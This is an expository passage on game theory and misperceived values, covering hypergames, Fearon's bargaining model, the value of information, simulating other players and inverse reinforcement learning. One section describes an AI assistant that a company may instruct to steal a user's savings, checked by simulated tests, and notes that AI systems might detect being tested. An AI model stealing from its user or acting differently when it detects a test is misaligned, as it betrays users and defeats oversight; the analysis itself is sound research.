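Iran did not give way, an American rescue mission failed in April 1980, and the last hostages went home after 444 days. The matrices fit these events, but Brams assigned the ranks years later, knowing how the crisis had ended. The example shows how a mistaken model of an opponent's values could make a threat fail, but it is weak evidence that this happened in Tehran.

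The finding that the error is harmless in a single independent choice extends to other games in which the mistaken player has a *dominant strategy*, an option that is best whatever the other player does. Stein (1990) points out in *Why Nations Cooperate* that a false belief about the other's preferences can change what such a player expects but not what it does. His example is the crisis between the United States and Japan in 1940–41. According to the rankings he uses, both countries would stand firm whatever the other did, and both preferred war to a compromise. Each may have expected the other to give in, but a correct model would have prevented only their surprise. A government's surprise is therefore not evidence that it would have acted differently had it known better.

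### What one error costs on average

Zwillinger and San Clemente set out to measure the cost of such errors across a whole class of games. They took every game in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes without ties. There are 78 of these if games that differ only in labels, or in which player is which, count once. (The figure of 144 given earlier counts the two players' positions separately.)

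In their set-up, player 1 has a model of how player 2 ranks the outcomes. Player 2's true ranking either matches the model or differs from it by one swap of neighbouring ranks, which gives four possible rankings. They compare such a swap to knowing a friend's four favourite desserts but mixing up the second and third. Player 1 is either sure of its model or knows only that one of the four rankings is true, in which case it chooses the strategy whose worst result is least bad. Player 2 may think that player 1 is sure or that it allows for all four. The loss is the difference between what player 1 gets and what it would get if it knew the true ranking.

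| Player 1 | Player 2 thinks player 1 | Games without a loss | Published average loss | Average over all 78 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is sure | is sure | 44 | 1.87 | 0.81 |
| is sure | allows for four | 56 | 1.70 | 0.48 |
| allows for four | is sure | 44 | 1.40 | 0.61 |
| allows for four | allows for four | 44 | 0.96 | 0.42 |

The last column is calculated from the published figures. The published averages cover only the games in which player 1's payoff changed (34 games in three conditions and 22 in the other). Multiplying each average by its number of affected games gives round totals of 63.5, 37.5, 47.5 and 32.75, but multiplying by 78 does not.

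Zwillinger and San Clemente's headline result is that a player who is sure of its model loses 54 per cent of what it could have had. They divide a loss of 1.87 by 3.48, the average payoff with complete information. But 3.48 is an average over all 78 games, and the loss averaged over the same games is 0.81, or about 23 per cent.

They also remark that adding uncertainty on either side makes player 1 worse off on average, but their table shows the opposite. Player 1's loss falls each time "is sure" changes to "allows for four", whichever average one uses. This makes sense for player 1's own uncertainty, since a player who knows it may be wrong can take precautions. It is less clear why player 1 should also do better when player 2 merely thinks it is uncertain.

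In one of their examples, planning for the worst protects player 1 from a mistake about player 2's preferences. If player 1 is sure of its model of player 2, it mixes its two options evenly and expects 2.5 on average. But if player 2's top two ranks are actually reversed, player 2 exploits the even mix and player 1 gets only 2. If player 1 instead allows for all four possible rankings and plans for the worst, it uses its first option a quarter of the time and gets 2.5 whichever ranking is true. If it thinks all four are equally likely, it can raise its average to about 2.75 by using that option almost half the time, but it then gets only about 2 against one of the four.

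The written summary also contradicts the table about which games are affected. It lists the prisoner's dilemma among 44 games in which player 1 loses under every condition, and the stag hunt among 22 in which it never loses. This looks reversed. In the prisoner's dilemma, player 1 has a dominant strategy, so it makes the same move whatever it believes about player 2. In the stag hunt, swapping player 2's top two ranks gives player 2 the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma player, who takes extra whatever player 1 does. If player 1 doesn't notice the swap and holds back, it gets its worst outcome. The table is therefore probably right, which would mean that a single error does player 1 no harm in more than half the games.

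Even with these corrections, the averages are only a rough guide. They treat ranks as amounts, so falling from best to second best counts the same as falling from third to worst. Many of the games also have several equilibria, and a loss may depend on which one the calculation uses. The survey doesn't cover the error in the hostage crisis, because it takes two swaps to get from Carter's model to Khomeini's ranking.

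Researchers had already studied this type of game for more than four decades in work on hypergames, though Zwillinger and San Clemente believed that nobody had. Their count of losses across all 78 games may well be new.

### Working back from what the players did

Hypergames can also help to explain behaviour that looks irrational. For example, it is puzzling when two players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if both have the payoffs in the matrix. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) describes a program that searches for beliefs under which such moves make sense. The program takes the true game and the observed moves, generates versions of the game that each player might have had in mind, and keeps those that pass a test. Under the strict test, the observed pair of moves must be an equilibrium in both players' versions, so neither player is surprised. Under a looser test, each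 player's own move need only belong to some equilibrium of that player's version, so the other's move may come as a surprise.

Trencsenyi allows four attitudes in the prisoner's dilemma. A selfish player ranks outcomes by its own payoff, an altruistic one by how much the other gets, and a hostile one by how little the other gets. A cooperative player likes mutual cooperation best and ranks the other outcomes by its own payoff. Each player's version of the game combines its own attitude with the one it attributes to the other.

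Mutual cooperation passes the strict test in the four versions where each player's attitude is either altruistic or cooperative. Since each player can have any of these versions in mind, 16 hypergames explain the same behaviour. Both players judge the other's attitude correctly in only four of them. One player is wrong in eight, and both are wrong in the other four. The players cooperate in all 16, so peace between two parties does not show that they understand each other.

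The number of explanations depends heavily on which rankings of the outcomes the modeller allows. If players could rank the four outcomes in any of the 24 possible orders, 144 versions would pass the strict test instead of four.

The second case study is the fall of France in 1940, which Bennett and Malcolm Dando had analysed as a hypergame in 1979. The French command considered two German attacks, one on the Maginot Line and one in the north. Reinforcing the north was its best choice in that game, but the Germans came through the Ardennes. With the French version of the game held fixed, the program finds only one German version that explains the attack, in which the Germans counted on the French going north. This agrees with Bennett and Dando's suggestion that the Germans had intelligence about French plans. The French overlooked a possible German move, but each command knew what the other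 wanted because their interests are directly opposed in the model.

The program gives a modeller a complete list of the beliefs that could explain an outcome under stated assumptions. Without one, a modeller can easily settle for the first explanation that fits, such as that the French command was incompetent. The program does not show which explanation on the list is true, and so far it handles only two players who each move once.

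### When a loss is also a conflict

The survey of 78 games measures only what player 1 loses. This need not have anything to do with conflict, as the stag hunt with the missed swap shows. Player 1 then has stag hunt preferences and player 2 has prisoner's dilemma preferences, as in the earlier mixed case of Column and Row. In ranks, the payoffs are:

| | Player 2 holds back | Player 2 takes extra |
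|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 holds back** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Player 1 takes extra** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

When both players have accurate beliefs, both take extra. This is a costly conflict because both would prefer mutual restraint. If player 1 holds back by mistake, the survey's method records a loss of 1, but the outcome is no longer a costly conflict because player 2 prefers it to any other. The error prevents the conflict by letting player 2 exploit player 1.

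The opposite error does cause conflict. In the lake example, it did so when the second fisher was wrongly sure that the first was greedy, and the first foresaw the large catch. A watchful state that wants no change makes the same error when it takes a similar state for an aggressor. Stein counts this as one of only two cases in which wrongly believing that the other side has a dominant strategy leads to an avoidable fight.

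Misjudging an opponent can also cause conflict when the mistaken state is an opportunist, which pushes when it expects the other to yield and yields when it expects the other to stand firm. Suppose the opportunist is sure that its opponent will always yield, but the opponent actually answers in kind. The opportunist pushes, the opponent pushes back, and they fight. If the opportunist is instead sure that the same opponent will never yield, it yields, the opponent does the same, and the mistake leads them to cooperate.

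## What knowing the other side's values is worth, and when it does harm

A false belief about an opponent can start a fight or prevent one, so correcting it does not always bring peace. Bargaining theory provides the best argument that it usually should. Fighting uses up resources that the two sides could have shared, so if each knew exactly what the other would get out of a fight, they could find a division that both preferred to fighting.

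### A fight in which nobody is mistaken

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the example of two parties that want to divide $100. They can also go to war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each at least $31.

More generally, suppose state A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost the two states c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, as shares of the prize. Both would then rather accept any division that gives A between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub> than fight. The ends of this range are the two sides' *reservation values*, the worst deals they would still accept. Fearon measures each side's costs relative to how much it cares about the prize, so a state that cares a lot holds out for more, and its opponent has to guess how much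 more.

Suppose a proposer makes a single offer on how to divide 100, and its opponent either accepts or fights. If they fight, the proposer gets 40, and the opponent gets 45 if it is resolute or 25 if it is weak. The proposer cannot tell which kind it faces. The opponent accepts any offer at least as good for it as fighting.

| Offer to the opponent | Proposer's payoff if the opponent is weak | Proposer's payoff if the opponent is resolute |
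|---|---|---|
| **25** | 75 (accepts) | 40 (fights) |
| **45** | 55 (accepts) | 55 (accepts) |

If w is the probability that the opponent is weak, the low offer has an expected payoff of 75w + 40(1 − w). This exceeds 55 when w is above 3/7 (about 43 per cent). At a probability of 60 per cent, the expected payoff is 61, so the proposer makes the low offer and four opponents in ten fight. These fights happen even though the proposer's estimate is exactly right, and each leaves the parties with 40 and 45 when an even split would have given them 50 each.

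The proposer gambles less when it has more to lose. If fighting left it with only 10, it would make the low offer only if there were at least a 69 per cent chance that the other side was weak. Fearon finds the same trade-off when the proposer can choose any demand. Its best demand usually carries some risk of war, unless it would lose too much by fighting.

The proposer has the same beliefs and makes the same offer each time, so whether there is a fight depends only on the opponent's type. *War Is in the Error Term* argues from this that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads.

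If the proposer knew each opponent's values, it would offer 25 to the weak and 45 to the resolute, and nobody would fight. With a 60 per cent chance that an opponent is weak, the proposer's average payoff would rise from 61 to 67. The opponents would gain nothing, since each would still get what fighting is worth to it.

If each opponent has a 30 per cent chance of being weak, the proposer offers everyone 45 and no fights occur. Knowing opponents' values would then only let the proposer cut the weak ones' share from 45 to 25. The proposer takes all the gains because it makes the only offer. If the two sides instead split the savings from not fighting, a resolute opponent would get 52.5 and would want the proposer to know its values.

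A wrong estimate can do more damage than uncertainty. If the proposer thinks 60 per cent of opponents are weak but only 30 per cent are, it makes the low offer and 70 per cent of them fight. If it makes the reverse mistake, it offers more than it needs to, but no one fights.

### Why the parties do not simply tell each other

A weak opponent that passed for a resolute one would get 45 instead of 25, so it has a reason to claim to be resolute, and the proposer learns nothing from the claim. Fearon proves that, as long as the proposer does not choose its demand at random, announcements that don't themselves affect either side's payoff change neither the demand nor the risk of war. Talk worked better in the arms race game because some states cared most about matching the other's move, whereas every opponent in this bargain wants the largest possible offer.

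Fearon finds this problem in the crisis of July 1914. Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted the warning because they knew Russia had a reason to sound tough. The foreign secretary, Jagow, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg hid Germany's position too. He did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do and pretended to support mediation. Britain may therefore have seen too late that it needed to give a stronger warning.

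An opponent can make its claim believable by doing something a weak opponent would not dare to do, such as mobilising troops. This works because mobilisation carries a real risk of war, so a state may have to risk the war it wants to avoid to show what it would fight for.

### Conflicts that knowledge cannot prevent

Two sides may understand each other perfectly and still fight because neither can rely on the other's promises. Fearon's main example is a declining state that attacks a rising one. I illustrate his argument here with made-up numbers. Two states divide 100 units this year and another 100 next year. If they fight, each side loses 10 units and the winner takes everything from then on. The declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war this year but only a 20 per cent chance next year.

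If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If it waits, it gets at most 100 this year. Next year the rising state will offer it only what war would then be worth to it, 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. Waiting therefore gives it at most 110, which is less than 130, so it attacks.

Both states would be better off if the declining state took 100 this year and 40 next year. The declining state would get 140 instead of the 130 it can expect from war, and the rising state would get 60 instead of 50. But both know that next year the rising state will be strong enough to keep 90 instead of 60. Knowing each other's values more accurately would not help. The states need someone to enforce the deal, or the rising state has to give up some of the strength it is about to gain.

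Powell (2006) argues that disputes over things nobody can divide are commitment problems too. Two claimants to a throne could draw lots for it, but somebody would have to make the loser accept the result.

### How a player can lose by being better informed

Extra information cannot hurt a person making a decision alone, because they can always ignore it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) explains that it can hurt when there are other players, because they may know about the information and change their own behaviour.

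Their example is two firms that make the same product. With made-up numbers, suppose the price is 12 minus total output, and production costs nothing. If the firms choose their output at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If the second firm sees the first firm's output before choosing, the first makes 6 units and earns 18, and the second can do no better than make 3 and earn 9. The second firm has more information but earns less. It would like to ignore what it saw and make 4 units, but the first firm knows that it won't.

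*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives a small payoff matrix with the same feature. The row player's payoffs come first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for the column player whatever the row player does, so the row player chooses Down and gets 2. Now suppose the row player can see the column player's choice before moving, and the column player knows this. If the column player chooses Left, the row player will answer with Down, and the column player gets 1. If the column player chooses Right, the row player will answer with Up, and the column player gets 2. The column player therefore chooses Right, and the row player gets 1 instead of 2. If looking is free but optional, both outcomes are equilibria, but if somebody pays the row player to look, the only equilibrium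 left is the one that is worse for the row player.

The row player loses because the column player knows that it can look. A secret look would have done it no harm.

Knowledge of values can backfire in the same way. In the earlier bargain, with its 30 per cent chance that the opponent is weak, suppose the opponent must first spend 30, which it cannot recover, to create the 100 that the two will divide. If the proposer cannot tell the types apart, it offers everyone 45, so both types take part and come out 15 ahead. If it can read their values, it will offer a weak opponent only 25. A weak opponent foresees a loss of 5 and stays away, so the proposer earns nothing from three opponents in ten and its average payoff falls from 55 to 38.5. Both sides would be better off if the proposer could not read the opponents' values, or could promise not to use what it read.

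Bertschinger and colleagues prove that in almost every game, some small change gives a player more information but a lower payoff, unless the allowed changes are restricted. They allow changes in many directions, so the theorem does not show that telling a player more usually hurts that player.

### When uncertainty restrains aggression

In the stag hunt, fear of an attack makes a player more likely to attack. Economists call aggressive moves in such a game *strategic complements*. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each would swerve if sure that the other will not. Here fear of an attack makes a player back down, so aggressive moves are *strategic substitutes*. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, point out that uncertainty can promote peace in games like chicken "by keeping greed in check".

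They set out the general model in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (2009). A player gains h by attacking. If the other attacks, the player loses c if it has attacked too, and d if it has not. With h = 2, c = 10 and d = 4, its payoffs are:

| Own move | Other is peaceful | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Peaceful** | 0 | −4 |
| **Attack** | 2 | −8 |

This player, an opportunist, attacks if it thinks the chance of being attacked is below one third, and otherwise keeps the peace. Suppose two opportunists meet, and each thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other is a hawk who always attacks. Both keep the peace and get 0.

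If each player learns that the other is only an opportunist, this peace is no longer an equilibrium, because each would attack a peaceful opponent. In one new equilibrium, one player attacks and gets 2 while the other gives way and gets −4. In another, each attacks a third of the time and gets about −1.3 on average. So correcting the false suspicion helps at most one player and may hurt both.

Uncertainty does not restrain everyone, though. Suppose the gain from attacking is spread evenly between −2 and 8 across players, with the same costs. Players with a gain above 6 always attack, those below 0 never do, and the rest are opportunists. If players know only this distribution, Baliga and Sjöström's equation has a single solution, in which everyone with a gain above 3 attacks. Opportunists below that threshold back down, and those above it attack because they expect others to back down.

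| | Both attack | One attacks | Neither attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Players do not know each other's gains** | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| **Players know each other's gains** | 4% | 92% | 4% |

The second row assumes that when two opportunists meet, one attacks and the other gives way. Half of all players attack whether or not they know each other's values, but with that knowledge they can choose their targets. As a result, there are far fewer encounters in which both players attack, and far fewer in which neither does. If the bolder of two opportunists always prevails, the average payoff rises from −0.75 to 0.24. For players who never attack, the payoff falls from −2 to −3.2, because everyone else can see that they won't resist.

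Baliga and Sjöström also describe a case in which doubt about an opponent's motives protects a country that hides its weapons. A major power may be greedy and attack a target that is probably unarmed, or fearful and attack one that is probably armed. Suppose the greedy type attacks if the chance of weapons is below 30 per cent, and the fearful type attacks if it is above 60 per cent. If a small country runs a weapons programme with a 40 per cent chance of success and keeps the result secret, neither type attacks.

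If inspectors publish whether the small country is armed, a fearful power attacks if it is and a greedy power attacks if it isn't. Secrecy also depends on the small country not knowing which type of power it faces. If everyone knew that the power was greedy, an armed country would show its weapons to deter it. The power would then take silence as proof that the country was unarmed, and attack.

Baliga and Sjöström have Saddam Hussein in mind, who hid the weapons he had in the early 1990s and later hid the fact that he had none. His case also shows the risk of secrecy, since the stated purpose of the 2003 invasion was to disarm Iraq. In the model, secrecy cannot prevent every attack if the chance of weapons at which the fearful type attacks is lower than the chance needed to deter the greedy type.

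### Simulating the other player

If a program's code is available, others can learn what it will do by running a copy first. Kovařík and colleagues analyse games in which one player can pay to do this. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage them. If the assistant cooperates, she and the company gain $25,000 each. If the company has told it to steal, she loses $100,000 and the company gains $150,000.

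Alice knows these payoffs, so her model of Bobble's values is already correct. That model gives her good reason to walk away, which leaves both with nothing. But she doesn't know what instructions Bobble has actually given.

Suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to run the assistant in a test environment that it cannot tell from the real one. There is now an equilibrium in which Bobble orders theft only 7 per cent of the time, while Alice tests the assistant five times in six and otherwise trusts it without testing. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

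Alice tests five times in six at any test cost between 0 and $20,000, because at that rate theft pays Bobble no better than honesty. A cheaper test changes only how often Bobble orders theft, which is 7 per cent of the time if a test costs $7,000 and 1 per cent if it costs $1,000. If Bobble stole less often than this, Alice would stop testing to save the money.

Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version for games in which lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle. In these games, both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the simulated player could commit to a move in advance. If simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, such a game nearly always has a new equilibrium that is better for both players than all the old ones. The players may still fail to reach it. In Alice's case, the equilibrium in which she walks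 away without testing still exists.

In other games the results differ:

- In a stag hunt, if somebody pays one player to simulate the other, only the good equilibrium remains. The simulated player can safely hold back because it knows the other will see this and do the same.
- In chicken, the same arrangement favours the simulated player. It can attack, knowing that the other will see this and give way.
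- In a game of pure conflict, only the simulator can gain.
- In a joint business where one partner protects the profits with a password, cheap simulation lets the other partner work out the password and steal the money. The first partner foresees this and never joins, so both lose.

Even in pure conflict, an agent that simulates its opponent may gain less than it expects. In *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information*, Young and Belmonte (2020) analyse a game in which one player hides a prize of either 1 or 2, and the other wins the prize by guessing which. Without any information, the guesser wins 2/3 on average. If the hider kept choosing as before, a guesser who always knew the answer would win 4/3 on average. But a hider who knows that the guesser has this information always hides the smaller prize, so the guesser wins only 1.

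Kovařík and colleagues also show that there is probably no efficient way to tell, for every game, whether simulation offers an outcome at least as good for both players as all the old ones. But the equilibria are easy to find in most games where simulation takes few resources. In practice, the other side might hand over fake code or change the program afterwards. An AI system might also notice that it is being tested, and Kovařík and colleagues expect this problem to grow as systems become more capable.

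### How visible values affect which values spread

So far, we have treated the players' values as fixed. But values can spread when people copy those who do well and designers copy agents that do well. If others can see an agent's values, they treat it differently, and this changes which values succeed.

The payoffs in the lake's prisoner's dilemma can be counted in fish. Each fisher gets 4 if both show restraint and 3 if both overfish. If only one overfishes, that fisher gets 5 and the other gets none. Some fishers are selfish and want as many fish as possible, and the others have stag hunt preferences.

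Suppose 80 per cent of fishers have stag hunt preferences, and nobody can see anyone's values. These fishers hold back, because an 80 per cent chance of a partner with the same preferences is enough for them. They catch 3.2 on average, while selfish fishers catch 4.6. If fishers copy whoever catches more, selfishness spreads. Once fewer than 75 per cent have stag hunt preferences, even the fishers who still have them stop holding back.

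If all the fishers can see each other's values, the cooperative ones hold back only with each other. They catch 3.8 on average, while the selfish ones catch 3. The cooperative fishers have the advantage even when they are rare, catching 3.1 when they make up 10 per cent of the fishers. Visible values therefore help cooperation spread here.

In the bargain over 100, stubborn opponents do better when the proposer can see that they are stubborn. Suppose every opponent gets 25 from a fight, but some hate giving in so much that they refuse any offer below 45. If the proposer can see this, it offers them 45 to avoid a fight, so they do better than opponents who would settle for 25. An opponent who visibly refuses anything below 59 does better still, because the proposer prefers keeping 41 to fighting. If the proposer can't see who is stubborn and offers everyone slightly more than 25, the stubborn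 opponents fight and get 25, slightly less than the others.

Proposers can become stubborn for the same reason. If a proposer insists on keeping at least 55 and an opponent insists on at least 59, no division satisfies both. They fight even though each knows the other's values perfectly, and end up with 40 and 25. Knowing each other's values accurately prevents conflict in any single bargain of this kind, but in the long run it may favor values that make conflict unavoidable.

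### Revealing values on condition

The weak opponents in the bargain hide their values because the proposer would use them to make a lower offer. They might reveal their values if the proposer first committed to a rule for how it would use them. Software agents that can read each other's code might be able to make such a commitment.

Suppose again that 60 per cent of opponents are weak. The proposer commits to giving any opponent that reveals its values 5 more than it would get by fighting. Nobody then fights. A weak opponent gets 30 instead of 25, a resolute one gets 50 instead of 45, and the proposer's average rises from 61 to 62.

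The opponents must be able to prove what they reveal, or the weak ones would claim to be resolute and get 50. The rule must also bind the proposer, which would rather offer 25 once it knows an opponent is weak.

Voluntary disclosure can still hurt weak opponents. If only 30 per cent of opponents are weak, every opponent would get 45 without disclosure, and there would be no fights for disclosure to prevent. Once the resolute opponents reveal their values to get 50, the proposer can tell that anyone who stays silent is weak and offer them 25. The weak opponents therefore reveal their values too and get 30, which is 15 less than they would get without disclosure.

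### When accuracy helps both, one or neither

| Situation | Effect of accurate value models |
|---|---|
| Both want to make matching choices, and doubt about values is the only obstacle | Both gain |
| One side makes a final offer, and doubt leads to fights | Fights stop, and the side making the offer gains |
| One side makes a final offer, and doubt makes it generous | The side making the offer gains at the expense of weak opponents |
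| Each side's best move is the same whatever the other wants | Neither gains |
| Neither side can trust the other to keep a deal | Neither gains |
| Two opportunists hold back because each fears the other is a hawk | One may gain, or both may lose |
| One side takes part only if its values stay private | Both lose |

A binding rule can change these results. If the proposer must share the savings from peace, it cannot use its knowledge against a weak opponent, so both sides gain in the second row. In the last row, a promise not to use the information would bring the other side back to negotiations.

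The effect of a value model also depends on whether the other side knows about it and can act on that knowledge before the two meet. An agent with a secret model can exploit a weak opponent, but the secret model does not deter the opponent from meeting it. An opponent that knows about the model can avoid the encounter, hide its values or commit to a tough position first. A designer who gives agents correct models of each other's values therefore also has to decide whether to tell them that the others have such models.

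## What observed actions can and cannot reveal about values

Agents whose designer gives them no models of each other's values have to infer those values from the actions they observe. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have developed methods for doing this, but the methods can mislead even an observer that sees every action correctly and reasons without error.

### From actions to values

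To infer values from actions, an observer needs a list of candidate values, a rule for how each candidate would lead to choices, and Bayesian updating to compare the candidates with the observed actions. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) apply this method to small games of giving. One person chooses between two ways of allotting points to herself and a stranger, and an observer tries to work out what she cares about.

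Suppose she can take 5 points and leave the stranger 1, or take 4 and leave him 4. The observer considers three candidates. A selfish chooser counts only her own points, a generous one adds half of the stranger's, and a competitive one subtracts half of the stranger's. People do not always pick the option they value more, so Stanley and colleagues use a *softmax* rule, under which the probability of choosing option A over option B is

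e<sup>U(A)/τ</sup> / (e<sup>U(A)/τ</sup> + e<sup>U(B)/τ</sup>).

U is the value of an option to the chooser, and τ, the *temperature*, measures how erratic she is. With a temperature of 1 and equal priors, the observer's beliefs change as follows when she chooses 4 points each:

| Candidate | Value of 5 and 1 | Value of 4 and 4 | Chance of choosing 4 and 4 | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
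| **Generous** | 5.5 | 6 | 62% | 33% | 64% |
| **Selfish** | 5 | 4 | 27% | 33% | 28% |
| **Competitive** | 4.5 | 2 | 8% | 33% | 8% |

The beliefs in the last column become the priors for the next choice. Stanley and colleagues use a fine grid of possible weights instead of three candidates, but the updating works the same way.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* applies this idea to whole courses of action. A program starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the program starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high reward.

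Values are *identifiable* from a certain kind of data if enough of that data would single out the true value model. If they are not identifiable, more than one value model will fit the data, however much of it an observer collects.

### The same behaviour from different values

A man who picks a can of anchovies off a shelf may want anchovies, but de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that he may instead want tuna and think the can contains it. Similarly, a fisher who takes extra every year may be greedy, or may care about the stock but overestimate how many fish are left. An observer who assumes the fisher knows how many are left will mistake the overestimate for greed.

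Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how far this ambiguity can go. They describe an agent by a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including all the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both. At least three explanations fit a fisher who always takes extra:

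- It wants as many fish as possible and acts sensibly.
- It wants as few fish as possible and always does the opposite of what would serve its aims.
- It wants nothing in particular and takes extra out of habit.

All three explanations predict every catch perfectly. Watching the fisher at other lakes would not help the observer choose between them, because the observer can assume any planner, however odd, and so extend each explanation to fit whatever the fisher does there. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

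This problem differs from two older ones in inverse reinforcement learning. First, doubling all of an agent's rewards does not change its behaviour, so an observer cannot infer their scale. This ambiguity is harmless because the agent still ranks its options in the same order. Second, different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal in one environment. If the agent always acts optimally, an observer can solve this problem by watching it in enough different environments.

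Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour doesn't reliably identify its values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. Some absurd explanations are hardly any longer, such as one in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever it actually does and 0 for anything else, and always picks the highest immediate reward. A realistic account of a person's aims and biases probably needs a longer program. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so an explanation with the opposite values is about as simple as the true one.

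The argument is partly informal because program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only that the true explanation will not be the shortest in a reasonable language.

Nobody would believe that the fisher wants as few fish as possible, because we assume that people are usually somewhat competent at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* and argue that an observer has to start with them, since it cannot learn them from behaviour alone. People often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions. Artificial agents with different designs might not share them.

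Researchers using inverse reinforcement learning usually assume that people choose better options more often and that their mistakes are random, as in the softmax rule. This assumption works poorly when someone keeps making the same mistake, because an observer who expects random errors to cancel out over time will interpret the repeated error as a preference.

### An offer based on the wrong motive

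Different values can also fit the same behaviour when everyone is rational. *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (Clifton, 2021) shows this with the *ultimatum game*. A proposer offers a responder a share of a pot of money, and the responder either accepts the split or refuses it, in which case neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about the money at stake would accept any positive offer, but in experiments people often refuse low ones.

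Clifton considers two motives for refusing. The responder may dislike unfair treatment, or may want a reputation for toughness that will bring better offers later. Let s be the offered share of the pot, and let the responder regard anything below 0.4 as unfair. It then values an unfair offer as follows:

- Accepting is worth s − F, where F is how much it dislikes being treated unfairly.
- Refusing is worth I, the future gain it expects from a tough reputation.

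The responder accepts an unfair offer if s is greater than F + I. Its behaviour therefore depends only on the sum of the two motives. Clifton compares two models of the responder with the same sum:

| | Fairness model | Reputation model |
|---|---|---|
| **Dislike of unfairness (F)** | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| **Expected gain from reputation (I)** | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| **Accepts, if it expects future dealings** | offers above 0.20 | offers above 0.20 |
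| **Accepts, if there is no future** | offers above 0.15 | offers above 0.05 |

A proposer that watches the responder play with others sees it refuse offers of 0.18 and accept offers of 0.22, as both models predict. Since any given response has the same probability under both models, Bayesian updating leaves the proposer's beliefs unchanged. A proposer that starts out giving the reputation model a 90 per cent chance of being true will still do so after a million rounds.

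Now the proposer meets the responder in a game that both know will not affect later games. Reputation is worthless here, so only F matters. Under either model, the responder will accept an offer just above 0.15, which leaves the proposer almost 0.85. An offer just above 0.05 would leave the proposer almost 0.95, but only if the reputation model is true. If that model has probability r, the lower offer is better when 0.95r is greater than 0.85, or when r is above about 89.5 per cent.

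At 50 per cent, the low offer has an expected payoff of only 0.475, so the proposer makes the safe offer. At 90 per cent, the low offer's expected payoff is 0.855, so the proposer makes it. If the responder dislikes unfairness, it refuses and both get nothing. This conflict leaves both worse off than an offer of 0.3 would have. The proposer would have kept 0.7, and the responder would have valued the offer at 0.15 after subtracting its dislike of the unfair split.

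The proposer here risks 0.85 for an expected gain of 0.005, so even slight risk aversion would have prevented the refusal. The gamble would be reasonable, like the low offer in Fearon's bargain, if nine in ten responders really were reputation builders. A proposer whose prior is far from the truth is a more serious case, because watching more games of the same kind will never correct that prior.

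An anonymous ultimatum game could distinguish the reputation model from the fairness model. If the responder gets an offer of 0.10 and knows that nobody will ever learn how it replied, it will accept under the reputation model and refuse under the fairness model. Experimenters often keep ultimatum games anonymous to rule out reputation as a motive, but this works only if the responder believes that the game is anonymous.

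Clifton suggests that designers choose an agent's priors carefully and make sure the agent considers all the models that fit the data. The second precaution would not have been enough here, since the proposer considered both models and still made the low offer.

### What several agents add

In the reputation model, the responder refuses because it thinks future proposers will hear about the refusal and conclude that it is tough. To judge whether this is its motive, an observer has to consider what the responder thinks others will infer, and each further layer of beliefs adds more models that might fit the refusal. With more than two agents, the observer also has to consider what each agent thinks about all the others.

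Agents may also create the ambiguity on purpose. An agent that refuses low offers to build a reputation wants others to think it would refuse them in any situation, so it benefits if they mistake it for an agent that hates unfairness. Fearon's weak opponents had a similar motive to hide their values.

Games with several equilibria cause another problem. Suppose two fishers hold back every year. If they choose afresh each year and neither has a reason to switch, an observer learns that each likes holding back at least as much as taking extra, as long as the other holds back. It learns nothing about what either would do if the other took extra. The first two of these payoffs are compatible with what it sees:

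| Fisher's values | Both hold back | Only this fisher takes extra | Only the other takes extra | Both take extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag hunt** | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Always prefers restraint** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

A fisher with the first set of values would respond to a neighbour's large catch by taking a large catch too, while one with the second set would keep holding back. The neighbour needs to know which kind of fisher it faces before a poor season, but years of peace provide no evidence. Peace is even consistent with a prisoner's dilemma if the fishers care about the future, because each may be holding back only out of fear of retaliation.

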